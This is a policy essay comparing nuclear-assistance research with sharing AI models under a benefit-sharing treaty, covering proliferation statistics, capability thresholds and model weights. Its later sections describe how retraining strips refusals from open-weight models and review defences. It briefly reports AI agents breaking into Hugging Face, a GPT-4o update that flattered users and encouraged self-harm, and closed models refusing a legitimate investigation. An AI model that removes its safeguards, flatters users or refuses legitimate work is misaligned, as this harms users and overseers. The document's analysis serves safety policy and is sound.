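An increase of several hundred percent can still leave the risk low, because it is relative to the starting risk. For example, if aid raised a hypothetical country's chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year from 0.2 percent to 0.6 percent, the risk would triple. If the annual risk *p* stayed constant, the chance of starting a programme at some point in 20 years would be 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is about 4 percent without aid and about 11 percent with it.

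Among 100 such countries, one would expect about four weapons programmes without aid and 11 with it. Aid therefore roughly triples the risk, although 89 of the 100 recipients would never start a programme. A supplier has to weigh the seven additional programmes against the good that the aid does in all 100 countries. Seven could easily be too many, since each one might end in a nuclear arsenal.

Kroenig lists 12 countries that received the most dangerous kind of nuclear aid. Three had the bomb by 2000, and North Korea followed in 2006. The other eight have not built a weapon, although Iran came close to having the material for one.

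### Power reactors

Miller tested the common belief that nuclear energy leads to nuclear weapons. He counted a country as having an energy programme only if it was running or building a power reactor. By 2009, 28 countries had met this definition without ever pursuing a bomb, including some in dangerous regions, such as Japan and both Germanys.

He then calculated how often countries started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. The last column below shows his rates multiplied by the number of country-years.

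| What counts as an energy programme | Annual chance of a weapons programme starting without one | Annual chance with one | Weapons programmes that started with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.25% | 0.17% | about 1 |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% | about 4 |

Under the wider definition, the risk more than doubles. But the higher rate comes from only about four programmes, and if energy programmes made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. One of the countries is Iran, which had stopped building its power reactor by the time its weapons work began. Without Iran, the effect shrinks and is no longer close to statistical significance.

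Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to build power reactors and better able to make bombs. After adjusting for this, Miller estimated that an energy programme raises the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40 percent, though he could not distinguish this effect from zero. A country's industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Seven of his nine versions of the analysis pointed to a lower risk in countries with energy programmes, but none of the nine gave a clear result.

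He concedes that weapons programmes are too rare for his tests to have much statistical power. They could therefore have missed a moderate harmful effect. His data are better evidence against the old view that reactors are a main cause of proliferation, since an effect that large should have shown up.

The order of events supports him. An energy programme came before the weapons programme in only five countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan). Of these, only Argentina had a working power reactor when its weapons programme began, and historians dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

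Energy programmes did not clearly help countries finish a weapon either. Since 1954, four of the nine countries that pursued a bomb with an energy programme have succeeded (44 percent), compared with three of the eight that pursued one without an energy programme (about 38 percent). North Korea is a doubtful case in the second group, and moving it to the first changes the rates to 50 percent and about 29 percent. With samples this small, the apparent effect of energy programmes can depend on how one country is classified.

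Miller thinks that politics offsets the technical capability a country gains from reactors, for two reasons. Regular purchases from foreign firms, visible sites and IAEA inspections give outsiders more chances to notice secret weapons work. And a country that depends on imported fuel and parts has more to lose from sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 produced fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

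Some governments that wanted to avoid attention pursued weapons without an energy programme. Israel secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help, and North Korea hid the construction of its reactors. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that Iraq could build a bomb by the 1990s only if it got a large foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq turned to enrichment instead, and by the 1991 Gulf War it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon.

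Suppliers can similarly learn from their own aid. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* sets out a mathematical model in which aid shortens the time a recipient needs to build a bomb but shows suppliers how skilled the recipient's scientists are. This helps suppliers judge what else to offer. Sometimes the information is worth the risk, but even in this model aid can lead to a bomb that the recipient would not otherwise have built.

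Suppliers impose the restraints Miller describes and can let them lapse. The United States began to require inspections at all of a customer's nuclear facilities only in 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did so in 1992. A Belfer Center policy brief based on his article warns that the decline of the American nuclear industry weakens these restraints, because the United States has less trade to use as leverage.

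His study also deliberately leaves out research reactors and training, because he argues that a link between nuclear knowledge in general and nuclear weapons would be close to true by definition. That choice makes sense for a debate about power stations in the Middle East, but it excludes CIRUS from his main test. His result therefore doesn't address the part of Fuhrmann's claim that India illustrates best.

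### Aid that slowed programmes down

Some researchers doubt that aid reliably speeds up a weapons programme. According to Kroenig's summary, Alexander Montgomery argued in 2005 that recipients still struggle if they lack tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn through long experience and find hard to write down. In his 2013 chapter "Stop Helping Me", Montgomery argued that assistance can even hold a programme back.

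A government that can buy finished machines has less reason to pay for the slow work of learning to make them, and its engineers may be unable to keep them running when they break down or the supplier leaves. Libya received enrichment technology and a weapon design from Pakistan's network and gave up its programme without building a bomb. Pakistan had Chinese technicians on site, which may be why similar imports worked so much better there.

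Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, examined Tito's Yugoslavia, a recipient rarely discussed in this debate. The Soviet Union gave it nuclear aid from 1956 to 1967. Yugoslavia considered building nuclear weapons but never took major steps towards them. However, one country cannot show how often aid fails to lead to weapons.

Evidence that aided programmes take longer may not show that aid slows them down. Countries with strong industries and experienced engineers need less foreign help, so the programmes that ask for it may be the ones that would have gone slowly anyway.

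### Who asks for aid, and who gets it

Nuclear assistance went to countries that asked for it and that suppliers approved, rather than being assigned at random. Comparing recipients with other countries can therefore mislead in either direction. If governments that already want a bomb ask for more help, aid will look more dangerous than it is. If suppliers turn away governments they distrust, aid will look safer than it is, because the remaining recipients were never likely to build weapons.

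There is good evidence of the first problem. In his dissertation, Fuhrmann found that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive civilian nuclear technology, and that countries legally committed not to build weapons were less likely to receive it. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that suppliers mainly wanted to strengthen their allies, their enemies' enemies and, if they were democracies themselves, other democracies. He found very little sign that worries about proliferation guided them. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig likewise attributes decisions to provide sensitive aid mostly to the supplier's strategic position. Suppliers were more willing to help a country that shared an enemy with them.

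A dangerous enemy can therefore lead a country both to receive nuclear assistance and to want a bomb. A researcher who sees the country receive assistance and then start a weapons programme may conclude that the assistance caused the programme, when the enemy's threat was the cause.

Fuhrmann tries to separate the effect of aid from the reasons states receive it by adjusting for other causes of proliferation, adding case studies of India and Pakistan, and analysing separately who receives aid. His results on starting a programme are more reliable than those on completing one, because aid that arrives after a programme has begun cannot have caused it to begin. But leaders may want a bomb, and seek aid, for years before the date historians give for the start of a programme. Brown and Kaplow study IAEA projects, which depend less on alliances than aid from a single government does, but recipients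 still choose whether to request help with crops or with uranium.

Kroenig also matched each observation of a country that had received sensitive aid with the most similar observation of one that had not. Before matching, 76 percent of the aided observations came from countries in a long-running rivalry, against 27 percent of the others. Afterwards the shares were 77 and 74 percent. The estimated effect of aid grew, with aided countries at nearly 13 times the risk of unaided ones. But researchers can match countries only on what they can measure, and nobody has a yearly record of how much each government wanted a bomb.

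His other step addresses that gap more directly by comparing only the 18 countries with weapons programmes, whose governments had all decided to try to build a weapon. The effect fell by about half but remained large. Some of these governments were surely more determined than others, and suppliers may have backed those most likely to succeed, so the true effect could be smaller still.

Miller adjusted for wealth, industry and security threats, and measured the start of weapons programmes a year after the energy programme to avoid confusing cause and effect. His results could still make reactors look too safe, because a supplier that requires inspections will tend to sell to governments that do not object to being inspected. This selection, rather than the reactors or inspections themselves, may explain some of the low rate of weapons programmes among the reactor owners he studied.

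### Which kinds of aid carry the strongest evidence

The case against nuclear assistance is strongest for help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design. Such help supplies the explosive material for a bomb or the means to make it. Its estimated effect is large and persists among countries that were already trying to build a bomb, but the exact size is very uncertain because only three recipients succeeded. The IAEA result on the fuel cycle suggests that aid through an international body also made weapons programmes more likely, though the same doubt remains about which countries ask for it.

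Whether training and research reactors made weapons programmes more likely is still disputed. Fuhrmann's broad result and India's history suggest a real danger, while Kroenig's test of foreign-built reactors points the other way. The risk probably varies a great deal with the type of reactor, the threats a recipient faces and the terms of supply, and a single average hides this variation. The evidence that reactors led to weapons programmes is weakest for power reactors under inspection, though Miller's data cannot rule out a moderate effect.

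Critics of AI benefit sharing who cite this research therefore have to say which kind of nuclear aid a proposed clause resembles. Defenders who cite Miller also have to justify the comparison, because the reactor owners he studied mostly remained dependent on foreign suppliers and open to inspection, and an AI recipient might be neither.

None of these studies measures how far the NPT's promise of aid limited proliferation by persuading countries to join. They compare countries that received aid with countries that did not, so a country that gave up its weapons plans partly in return for aid is counted simply as a recipient without a bomb. *Supply to Deny* argues that research on the dangers of aid has overshadowed the role of nuclear supply in preventing proliferation. Kroenig found that NPT members were less likely to acquire weapons, but that may be partly because countries that did not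 want weapons had the least reason to stay out of the treaty.

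## Where civilian capability ends and dangerous capability begins

The critics' second premise is that shared AI resources would bring recipients closer to dangerous AI. To test it, a negotiator would need to know which of those resources are like an enrichment plant and which are like a hospital's supply of medical isotopes. Many writers on AI think nobody can draw such a line, and they tend to underestimate how much trouble nuclear negotiators had drawing theirs.

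### Enrichment as a measurable line

The IAEA classes uranium as low-enriched if less than 20 percent of it is uranium-235, and as highly enriched at 20 percent or more. Below 20 percent, a bomb would need impractically large amounts of uranium. Inspectors therefore aim to detect the diversion of 25 kg of uranium-235 within about a month if it is in highly enriched uranium, and of 75 kg within a year if it is in low-enriched uranium.

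Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment with an instrument. In early 2023 they took samples at Fordow, where Iran had declared enrichment to 60 percent, and found particles enriched to 83.7 percent. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation. Governments could argue about that explanation, but the figure was not in dispute.

The 20 percent threshold for uranium enrichment is a convention with no special basis in physics. A plant that reaches it has already done about nine-tenths of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. The threshold is useful because governments agreed on it and anyone with the right equipment will measure the same enrichment level. It also restricts civilian users little, since most power reactors run on fuel enriched well below 20 percent.

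### Disputes over where the line lay

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) that "hard lines" separate peaceful and military nuclear work. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing used fuel, and they claim that neither process has a peaceful purpose. But the lines are less clear than they suggest, because Japan reprocesses fuel to recycle the plutonium in power reactors, and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium.

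The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line between civilian and dangerous capability lay, and that thresholds result from political, legal and technical negotiation. In her account, governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

India's 1974 test fits her description, since India and Canada disagreed over whether a nuclear explosion could be peaceful. So does the long dispute over whether Article IV of the NPT gives Iran a right to enrich uranium. A third dispute was over the meaning of "weapon-grade". In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil a reprocessing plant. According to *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones 2018), the Germans defended the sale by claiming that weapon-grade plutonium could contain no more than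 2 percent plutonium-240, an isotope that complicates bomb design. That was the strictest level the United States had used for its own weapon-grade plutonium, and it had kept to it only until 1949. The American level then rose to 3.8 percent, to 5.5 percent in 1951 and to almost 9 percent by 1954, before the United States settled on 6 percent in 1959.

Röhrlich's reply weakens the contrast between nuclear technology and AI, because it means that the line between civilian and dangerous nuclear capability was also partly political. But negotiators over uranium at least had a quantity to measure, and AI negotiators may not have one.

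### Denaturing, a line that moved

People hoped to make nuclear material safe to share even before Atoms for Peace. In the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, American officials and scientists proposed a way to spread nuclear energy without spreading the bomb. The scientists included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs.

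The group observed that peaceful and military work were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". If a treaty banned only bombs, inspectors would have to work out what each country meant to do with identical plants. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. The group therefore wanted an international body to own and run everything dangerous, beginning with uranium mines. Under this plan, a country opening its own mine would be a danger signal, whatever it said the uranium was for. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that the group focused on uranium because without it "no amount of knowledge could possibly make an atomic bomb".

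National governments and private firms could conduct any activity the group considered safe. It put radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors in this category and, with more hesitation, some large power reactors. Its case for the reactors relied partly on denaturing, a term from the alcohol trade, where producers add something to make alcohol undrinkable. A nuclear supplier would mix the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element, producing a material that could still fuel a reactor but not readily make a bomb. Because the two isotopes behave alike chemically, a recipient would need a large and technically difficult plant to separate them.

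The group claimed only that its distinction between safe and dangerous could be useful "without being completely sharp or fixed for all time", and it wrote that future methods might make denatured material usable in bombs. Time magazine nevertheless described denaturing as the "heart & soul" of the plan, which it understood as a proposal to hand out harmless material freely.

Twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, soon clarified *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) in a State Department press release about it. They thought a country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. But they warned against counting on even one year without reasonable assurance that no such plant already existed. They also said that a system of control based only on denaturing could not be adequate.

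The international monopoly never came about, because the Soviet Union rejected the version the United States proposed at the United Nations. But people continued to believe in denatured plutonium. Plutonium from power reactors contains a good deal of plutonium-240, and many people in the nuclear industry assumed that this made it useless for weapons. The United States successfully tested a nuclear explosive made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962 but did not declassify the fact until July 1977, according to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*.

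During those fifteen years, France agreed to sell a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, and West Germany made its deal with Brazil. In 1970 J. Carson Mark, head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, hinted publicly that people had "dangerously exaggerated" the protection denaturing gave. Jones, who belonged to a research team that pressed the US government to admit the danger, quotes an official briefing from November 1976 that called the idea of denatured plutonium "fallacious". These disclosures added to the pressure on France and West Germany, and neither completed its sale.

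Some people in the industry still argue that such weapons would be impractical, and Jones firmly opposes plutonium fuel. But the IAEA applies its safeguards to both grades of plutonium.

Denaturing failed as a dividing line partly because it depended on what weapon designers could do in the mid-1940s, and their skills improved. Secrecy made this worse, because the people who knew denaturing had become less reliable could not tell the buyers and sellers who depended on it. An AI model's built-in safeguards are similarly meant to keep it useful for ordinary work but hard to use for harm, and someone who has the weights can often remove them with further training.

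### The claim that AI has no weapons grade

Hatz and her co-author see AI's lack of an equivalent to weapons-grade material as an obstacle to any grand bargain on AI, because states would be trading access to benefits for limits that nobody can define. Klyman and Piliero illustrate the same problem with a system that helps scientists synthesise new drug compounds. It could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins, and no "mode" of the software separates the two uses.

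*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the inputs to AI are harder to control than those to nuclear weapons. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few people can get. AI chips are the nearest equivalent, but smugglers have moved them in large numbers, Chinese firms may learn to make comparable ones, and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

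This is a difference of degree, and Klyman and Piliero themselves regard compute as one aspect of AI that governments can control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a larger difference. Some of the researchers it covers note that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. A person with a copied model has the finished product and needs only machines to run it on, whereas a person in 1946 with complete knowledge of the bomb could not build one without uranium.

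The AI Frontiers commentators also argue that even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. This seems right about a country's general power, and it suggests that a supplier could share a model somewhat behind the best without losing much of its lead. The argument is less convincing about misuse. A model's skill may rise smoothly, but an attacker either ends up with a working weapon or does not, so a small improvement at the wrong point could matter a great deal, and nobody knows in advance where that point is.

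Other objections concern the nuclear analogy as a whole. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports that participants in its discussions considered the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons certain and fairly well understood, and those of AI uncertain, changeable and spread across military and civilian life. Hatz adds that private firms dominate AI development, software is hard to monitor, and no event like Hiroshima has produced a common view of AI's danger. She still defends the comparison because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful, and denaturing is a good example of this.

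The comparison with nuclear technology may also fit only some kinds of AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that nuclear-style controls could suit AI that threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he thinks the rules for genetic engineering may be a better model. A single benefit-sharing package could contain both kinds.

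### Three dangers that sharing could feed

"Dangerous capability" covers more than one danger, and a line that guards against one may be useless against another.

The most direct risk is misuse of an existing system, such as a criminal group using a shared model to attack a power grid. Sharing could also help a recipient build a more powerful system, which is closer to what worried nuclear suppliers, since nobody can use a power reactor as a bomb. And it could increase the number of developers racing each other, leaving less time for safety work. Hatz and her co-author list misuse, arms races and the erosion of human control among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Sharing could contribute to that erosion if a new developer builds a system it cannot manage, or if an established one neglects safety work to stay ahead.

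These dangers come from different goods. A finished model may help a criminal who can query it, while teaching the recipient little about building a better one. A training cluster can help the recipient build better models, but it does no harm until someone trains or runs something on it. Whether a transfer adds to racing depends mostly on the recipient's ambitions and how close it is to the leading developers, so this danger can't be detected by testing the goods alone.

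### Training compute, tested capability and narrow purpose

Training compute is the total amount of calculation that developers use to train a model. It looks the most like enrichment of the candidates for an AI line, because it is a number that developers can estimate before they start and because very large training runs need large data centres. A compute line mainly addresses the danger that a recipient will build something more powerful, and both the Miotti and MIRI treaties rely on one.

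But a given amount of compute produces more capable models as training methods improve, while the explosive power of a given amount of uranium-235 is fixed. A fixed compute cap would therefore allow more capable models each year. It would also miss some of the gains from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one.

Another option is to test what a model can do. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a developer's promise to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain capability. Hatz and her co-author suggest that a bargain between states could use such triggers in place of a weapons-grade threshold, which AI lacks, since development could continue until an evaluation found a dangerous capability.

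Companies already use thresholds of this kind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's cyber abilities as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated the model Critical, and two days later it began a restricted release.

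Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers models that could help make novel weapons capable of far greater damage. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model below a company's highest threshold can therefore still be a serious concern for a treaty.

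The companies write these thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what follows from the results. Outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test some models before release, usually with access granted by the developer. Such testing is much less independent than an IAEA inspector taking a sample at Fordow. A supplier eager to sell could adopt a lenient threshold, much as West Germany picked a convenient definition of weapon-grade. A supplier that wanted to keep recipients dependent could adopt a very strict threshold and justify it on safety grounds.

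Even honest testers can underestimate what a model can do, a problem that does not arise with uranium. Someone with more time, better tools or the ability to train the model further may get more out of it than the testers did, so a pass is weaker evidence than a fail. Terms such as "significant help" also require judgement, so two competent teams could reach different verdicts on the same results.

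The last candidate is narrow purpose, under which suppliers would share systems made for particular civilian jobs. The Acheson-Lilienthal group looked for activities that were "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons", whatever the operator intended. Some AI systems come close to that standard. A model trained only to recognise crop diseases in photographs can't write malicious software. But a general model keeps its other abilities even if the supplier labels it an agricultural adviser. Purpose is therefore a good line only when it limits what the system has learned, rather than just describing what the recipient has promised to do.

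### Three hard cases

Three systems that a recipient might plausibly ask for show how far these lines disagree.

| System | Training compute | Tested capability | Narrow purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-discovery model | Usually low enough to share | Depends on whether it can design poisons | Allowed |
| Tool that finds software flaws | Depends on the model underneath | Likely to be refused if it works on well-defended systems | Allowed if the purpose is defence |
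| General assistant for a health ministry | May be refused if it is a frontier model | Refused for the strongest models, allowed for weaker ones | Refused as too general |

The drug-discovery model easily passes two of the tests but shows why neither is enough. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that their drug-discovery software could propose thousands of highly toxic molecules within hours, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of the molecules, and anyone who tried would have needed skilled chemists, a laboratory and ingredients that many countries control. Those obstacles reduce the danger of misuse but don't remove it. Testing such a model properly takes people who understand chemical weapons. Many of them work for governments that would not want to publish the results, so a recipient could be told only that its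 request had failed, just as buyers of reactors once had to take official silence about plutonium on trust.

The flaw-finding tool is a harder case because its benefit and danger grow together. A list of weaknesses in a hospital's software helps the hospital's engineers repair them and helps an intruder break in. A tool too weak to help the intruder would probably miss the flaws that the engineers most need to find. The likeliest misuser might be the recipient's own intelligence service, and a pledge of defensive use would restrain it about as little as India's peaceful-use pledge on the CIRUS reactor restrained India. Whether the tool is used for defence or attack depends on whose software it examines, and no one can determine that by inspecting the model.

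Of the three, the health ministry has the most harmless purpose but might receive the most dangerous system. It wants to translate leaflets, summarise guidelines and forecast demand for vaccines. A frontier model could do all of this, but it would also bring programming and chemistry skills the ministry didn't ask for. If the ministry held the weights, other parts of the government could use those skills, perhaps to help build further models. An older or smaller model would probably be good enough for most of the ministry's tasks, so a capability test would leave it with most of the benefit, much as the 20 percent line leaves power stations with their fuel.

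The critics' second premise is therefore plausible for the flaw-finding tool and weak for a modest model that drafts health leaflets. It can't be settled for AI as a whole. Of the three lines, tested capability comes closest to the right answer in these cases, but it is the hardest to verify and the quickest to go out of date. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability, the level below Critical, in February 2026, seven months before it designated Astra as Critical. A clause that relied on capability tests would need a much faster way to revise its thresholds than the NPT's amendment process, which requires the approval of a majority of the treaty's parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers. The people revising the thresholds would also need to see test results that companies and governments may prefer to keep secret.

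## Sharing model weights

A state that receives a model's weights can run the model if it has enough computers, even without the training data or the engineers who built it. Weights are also harder to take back than most other benefits a benefit-sharing clause could promise.

The files are easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection already offers several models of this size for download. In July 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the download is only 1.56 terabytes, which is a little over half a byte per weight. Running Kimi K3 on Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip with 141 gigabytes of memory, would take at least 12 chips just to hold the weights. Most governments and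 well-funded criminal groups could afford that.

### What the recipient gains and the supplier loses

A recipient with the weights can run the model privately, copy it and retrain it on its own data. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) lists advantages of this: no data goes back to the provider, and the provider can't change or retire a model that a user has built services on.

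Having a model's weights can also help when a supplier's safeguards would block legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's investigators found that leading closed models refused to help because they misclassified the investigation as an attack. The company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

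Once it shares the weights, the supplier can no longer see what users do. Anthropic recently found accounts using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned them. It could do this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. If a government ran its own copy, Anthropic would have no logs to search or accounts to ban.

The supplier also cannot correct its mistakes once it has shared the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer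 can slow the spread of an open-weight model by no longer distributing it, but the existing copies keep working.

A treaty body would have the same problem. If a recipient broke the agreement, its partners could cut off hosted access the same day, but they could not switch off weights they had already delivered. Their remaining leverage would be the ability to withhold the next model.

### Spent fuel and deleted files

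Nuclear suppliers can reduce the risk of a transfer by arranging to take dangerous material back. Russia has agreed to take back the used fuel from Iran's Bushehr plant, although so far the fuel has been accumulating in storage there. If Russia did collect it, inspectors could check that it had gone. A reactor like Bushehr's holds 163 fuel assemblies, which are metal bundles more than four metres long with individual serial numbers. Used assemblies are so radioactive that moving them requires a heavy shielded cask.

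A recipient that agreed to give up a model could only delete it. Inspectors could watch technicians wipe every drive in a data centre and still not know whether somebody had copied the file earlier, since copying leaves the original unchanged. The recipient might also have retrained the model and saved the result under another name. Casper and colleagues describe methods for tracing a model's ancestry from its weights, but investigators would have to find the copy before they could use these methods.

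Nuclear accounting also fails when a government shuts inspectors out, as Iran has done, but the IAEA still knows how much highly enriched uranium it is looking for. With model weights, nobody could tell how many copies were unaccounted for, or whether any were.

### How well refusals survive

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that check inputs and outputs. A recipient running its own copy can leave the filters out. Refusals are part of the model, so whether they survive retraining matters more than the filters do.

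Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do by retraining it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. After retraining, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and was about as capable as before. The researchers then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and at breaking into computers.

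The retrained model still scored below OpenAI's o3 on most tests, and it was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that the model had not reached the company's "High" risk level in biology, chemistry or cyber. The release was therefore defensible because the model fell below that threshold even without its safeguards. That reasoning would not apply to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical in cyber.

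Results from 2026 are also discouraging. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers led by the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit, managed to tamper with all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported that safeguards barely hindered its cyber tests of two leading Chinese models. Some models have little protection to remove in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it.

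These laboratory tests don't show how often criminals or governments succeed in using altered models to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the real-world effectiveness of protections for open-weight models a key gap in the evidence. But anyone supplying weights under a treaty would be unwise to rely on the model refusing harmful requests. A state could easily afford the attack that OpenAI simulated, and cheaper attacks have often worked.

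### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Retraining can remove a model's refusals because the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep that knowledge out from the start. In the main test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without certain biology content.

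The researchers built a list of technical terms from a collection of papers related to biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded any document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed about 8 percent of the main training set. A less strict version used a second, smaller model to identify harmless documents among those flagged and keep them in the data for the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

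The filtered models did much worse on questions about the missing biology, and in the harder question format they did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology. They then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of this retraining, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood.

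Ordinary retraining didn't restore the missing knowledge either. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, an alternative safeguard, added after training, quickly failed. A health ministry could disable that kind of safeguard by accident while adapting a model to its own needs.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, and they answered well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Adding the competing protection helped, but no combination the researchers tried withstood both retraining and supplied documents. They concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They think the real obstacle would be finding good material to retrain on, since the harmless collection they used, along with its companion datasets and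 tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce. That might stop a small group, but probably not a government with its own biologists.

OpenAI had less success with a milder measure. It roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology skills. This is weak evidence against filtering, because a model can presumably learn a fact from half as many mentions.

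It is also unclear how far the good results extend. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested models about 1/400 the size of Kimi K3, using multiple-choice questions rather than laboratory work. Filtering seems to suit precise scientific knowledge that appears in relatively few documents. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can limit a dangerous skill closely tied to a useful one, as attacking computers is to defending them, so its value for a tool that finds software flaws is uncertain. A broad filter might also remove some of the infectious-disease knowledge that a health ministry wants.

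### Training models to resist tampering

Other methods try to suppress dangerous knowledge that a model has already learned and make it hard to recover. Developers often report that their methods withstand thousands of retraining examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best fail within several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure. The methods that last longest tend to make the model less fluent and less knowledgeable in general. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* gives a lower estimate, saying that current techniques can be undone with dozens of examples in a few minutes.

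O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, hoping that errors would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. The approach failed, and models trained on the false documents often scored higher on the biology tests, perhaps because they had learned the subject's vocabulary from the documents.

A more promising approach starts earlier. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text from the training data and periodically adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. Reversing this took over 20 times as much medical text as reversing filtering alone. The trade-off between suppressing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge improved as the models got larger, although the 20-fold result comes from a model with only a billion weights. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and a real supplier would want to suppress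 a small part of biology while keeping related medical knowledge, which is probably harder.

These results all measure how hard it is to restore knowledge, but as Casper and colleagues note, enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A supplier can reasonably hope that safeguards will stop amateurs from using a model dangerously, but has much less reason to expect them to stop a state.

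### Encrypted weights on sealed hardware

A supplier could also try to let a recipient run a model without being able to read its weights. It would encrypt the weights and send them to a data centre in the recipient's country. Each chip there would hold a secret key that its owner could not extract. The chip would prove to the supplier that it was genuine and running approved software, and the supplier would then release a separate key to decrypt the weights inside the chip. The recipient's officials could send questions and get answers, but could not copy the model in usable form.

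This could restore some of the supplier's control. If the chips needed a new licence every month, the supplier could stop the model by withholding the licence, much as controls built into chips might limit what else they run. The recipient could keep its questions private, which hosted access does not guarantee. But the recipient would still depend on the supplier, and could retrain the model only as far as the supplier allowed.

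Casper and colleagues call this hardware locking. They note that ordinary software has used similar protection, but they find it unclear whether hardware locking would work for staged releases of AI models and expect it to help only in niche cases. They are doubtful partly because it would mean supporting a large and changing group of users with specialised hardware. A treaty supplier would have an easier job because it would support only one model, perhaps in a single building.

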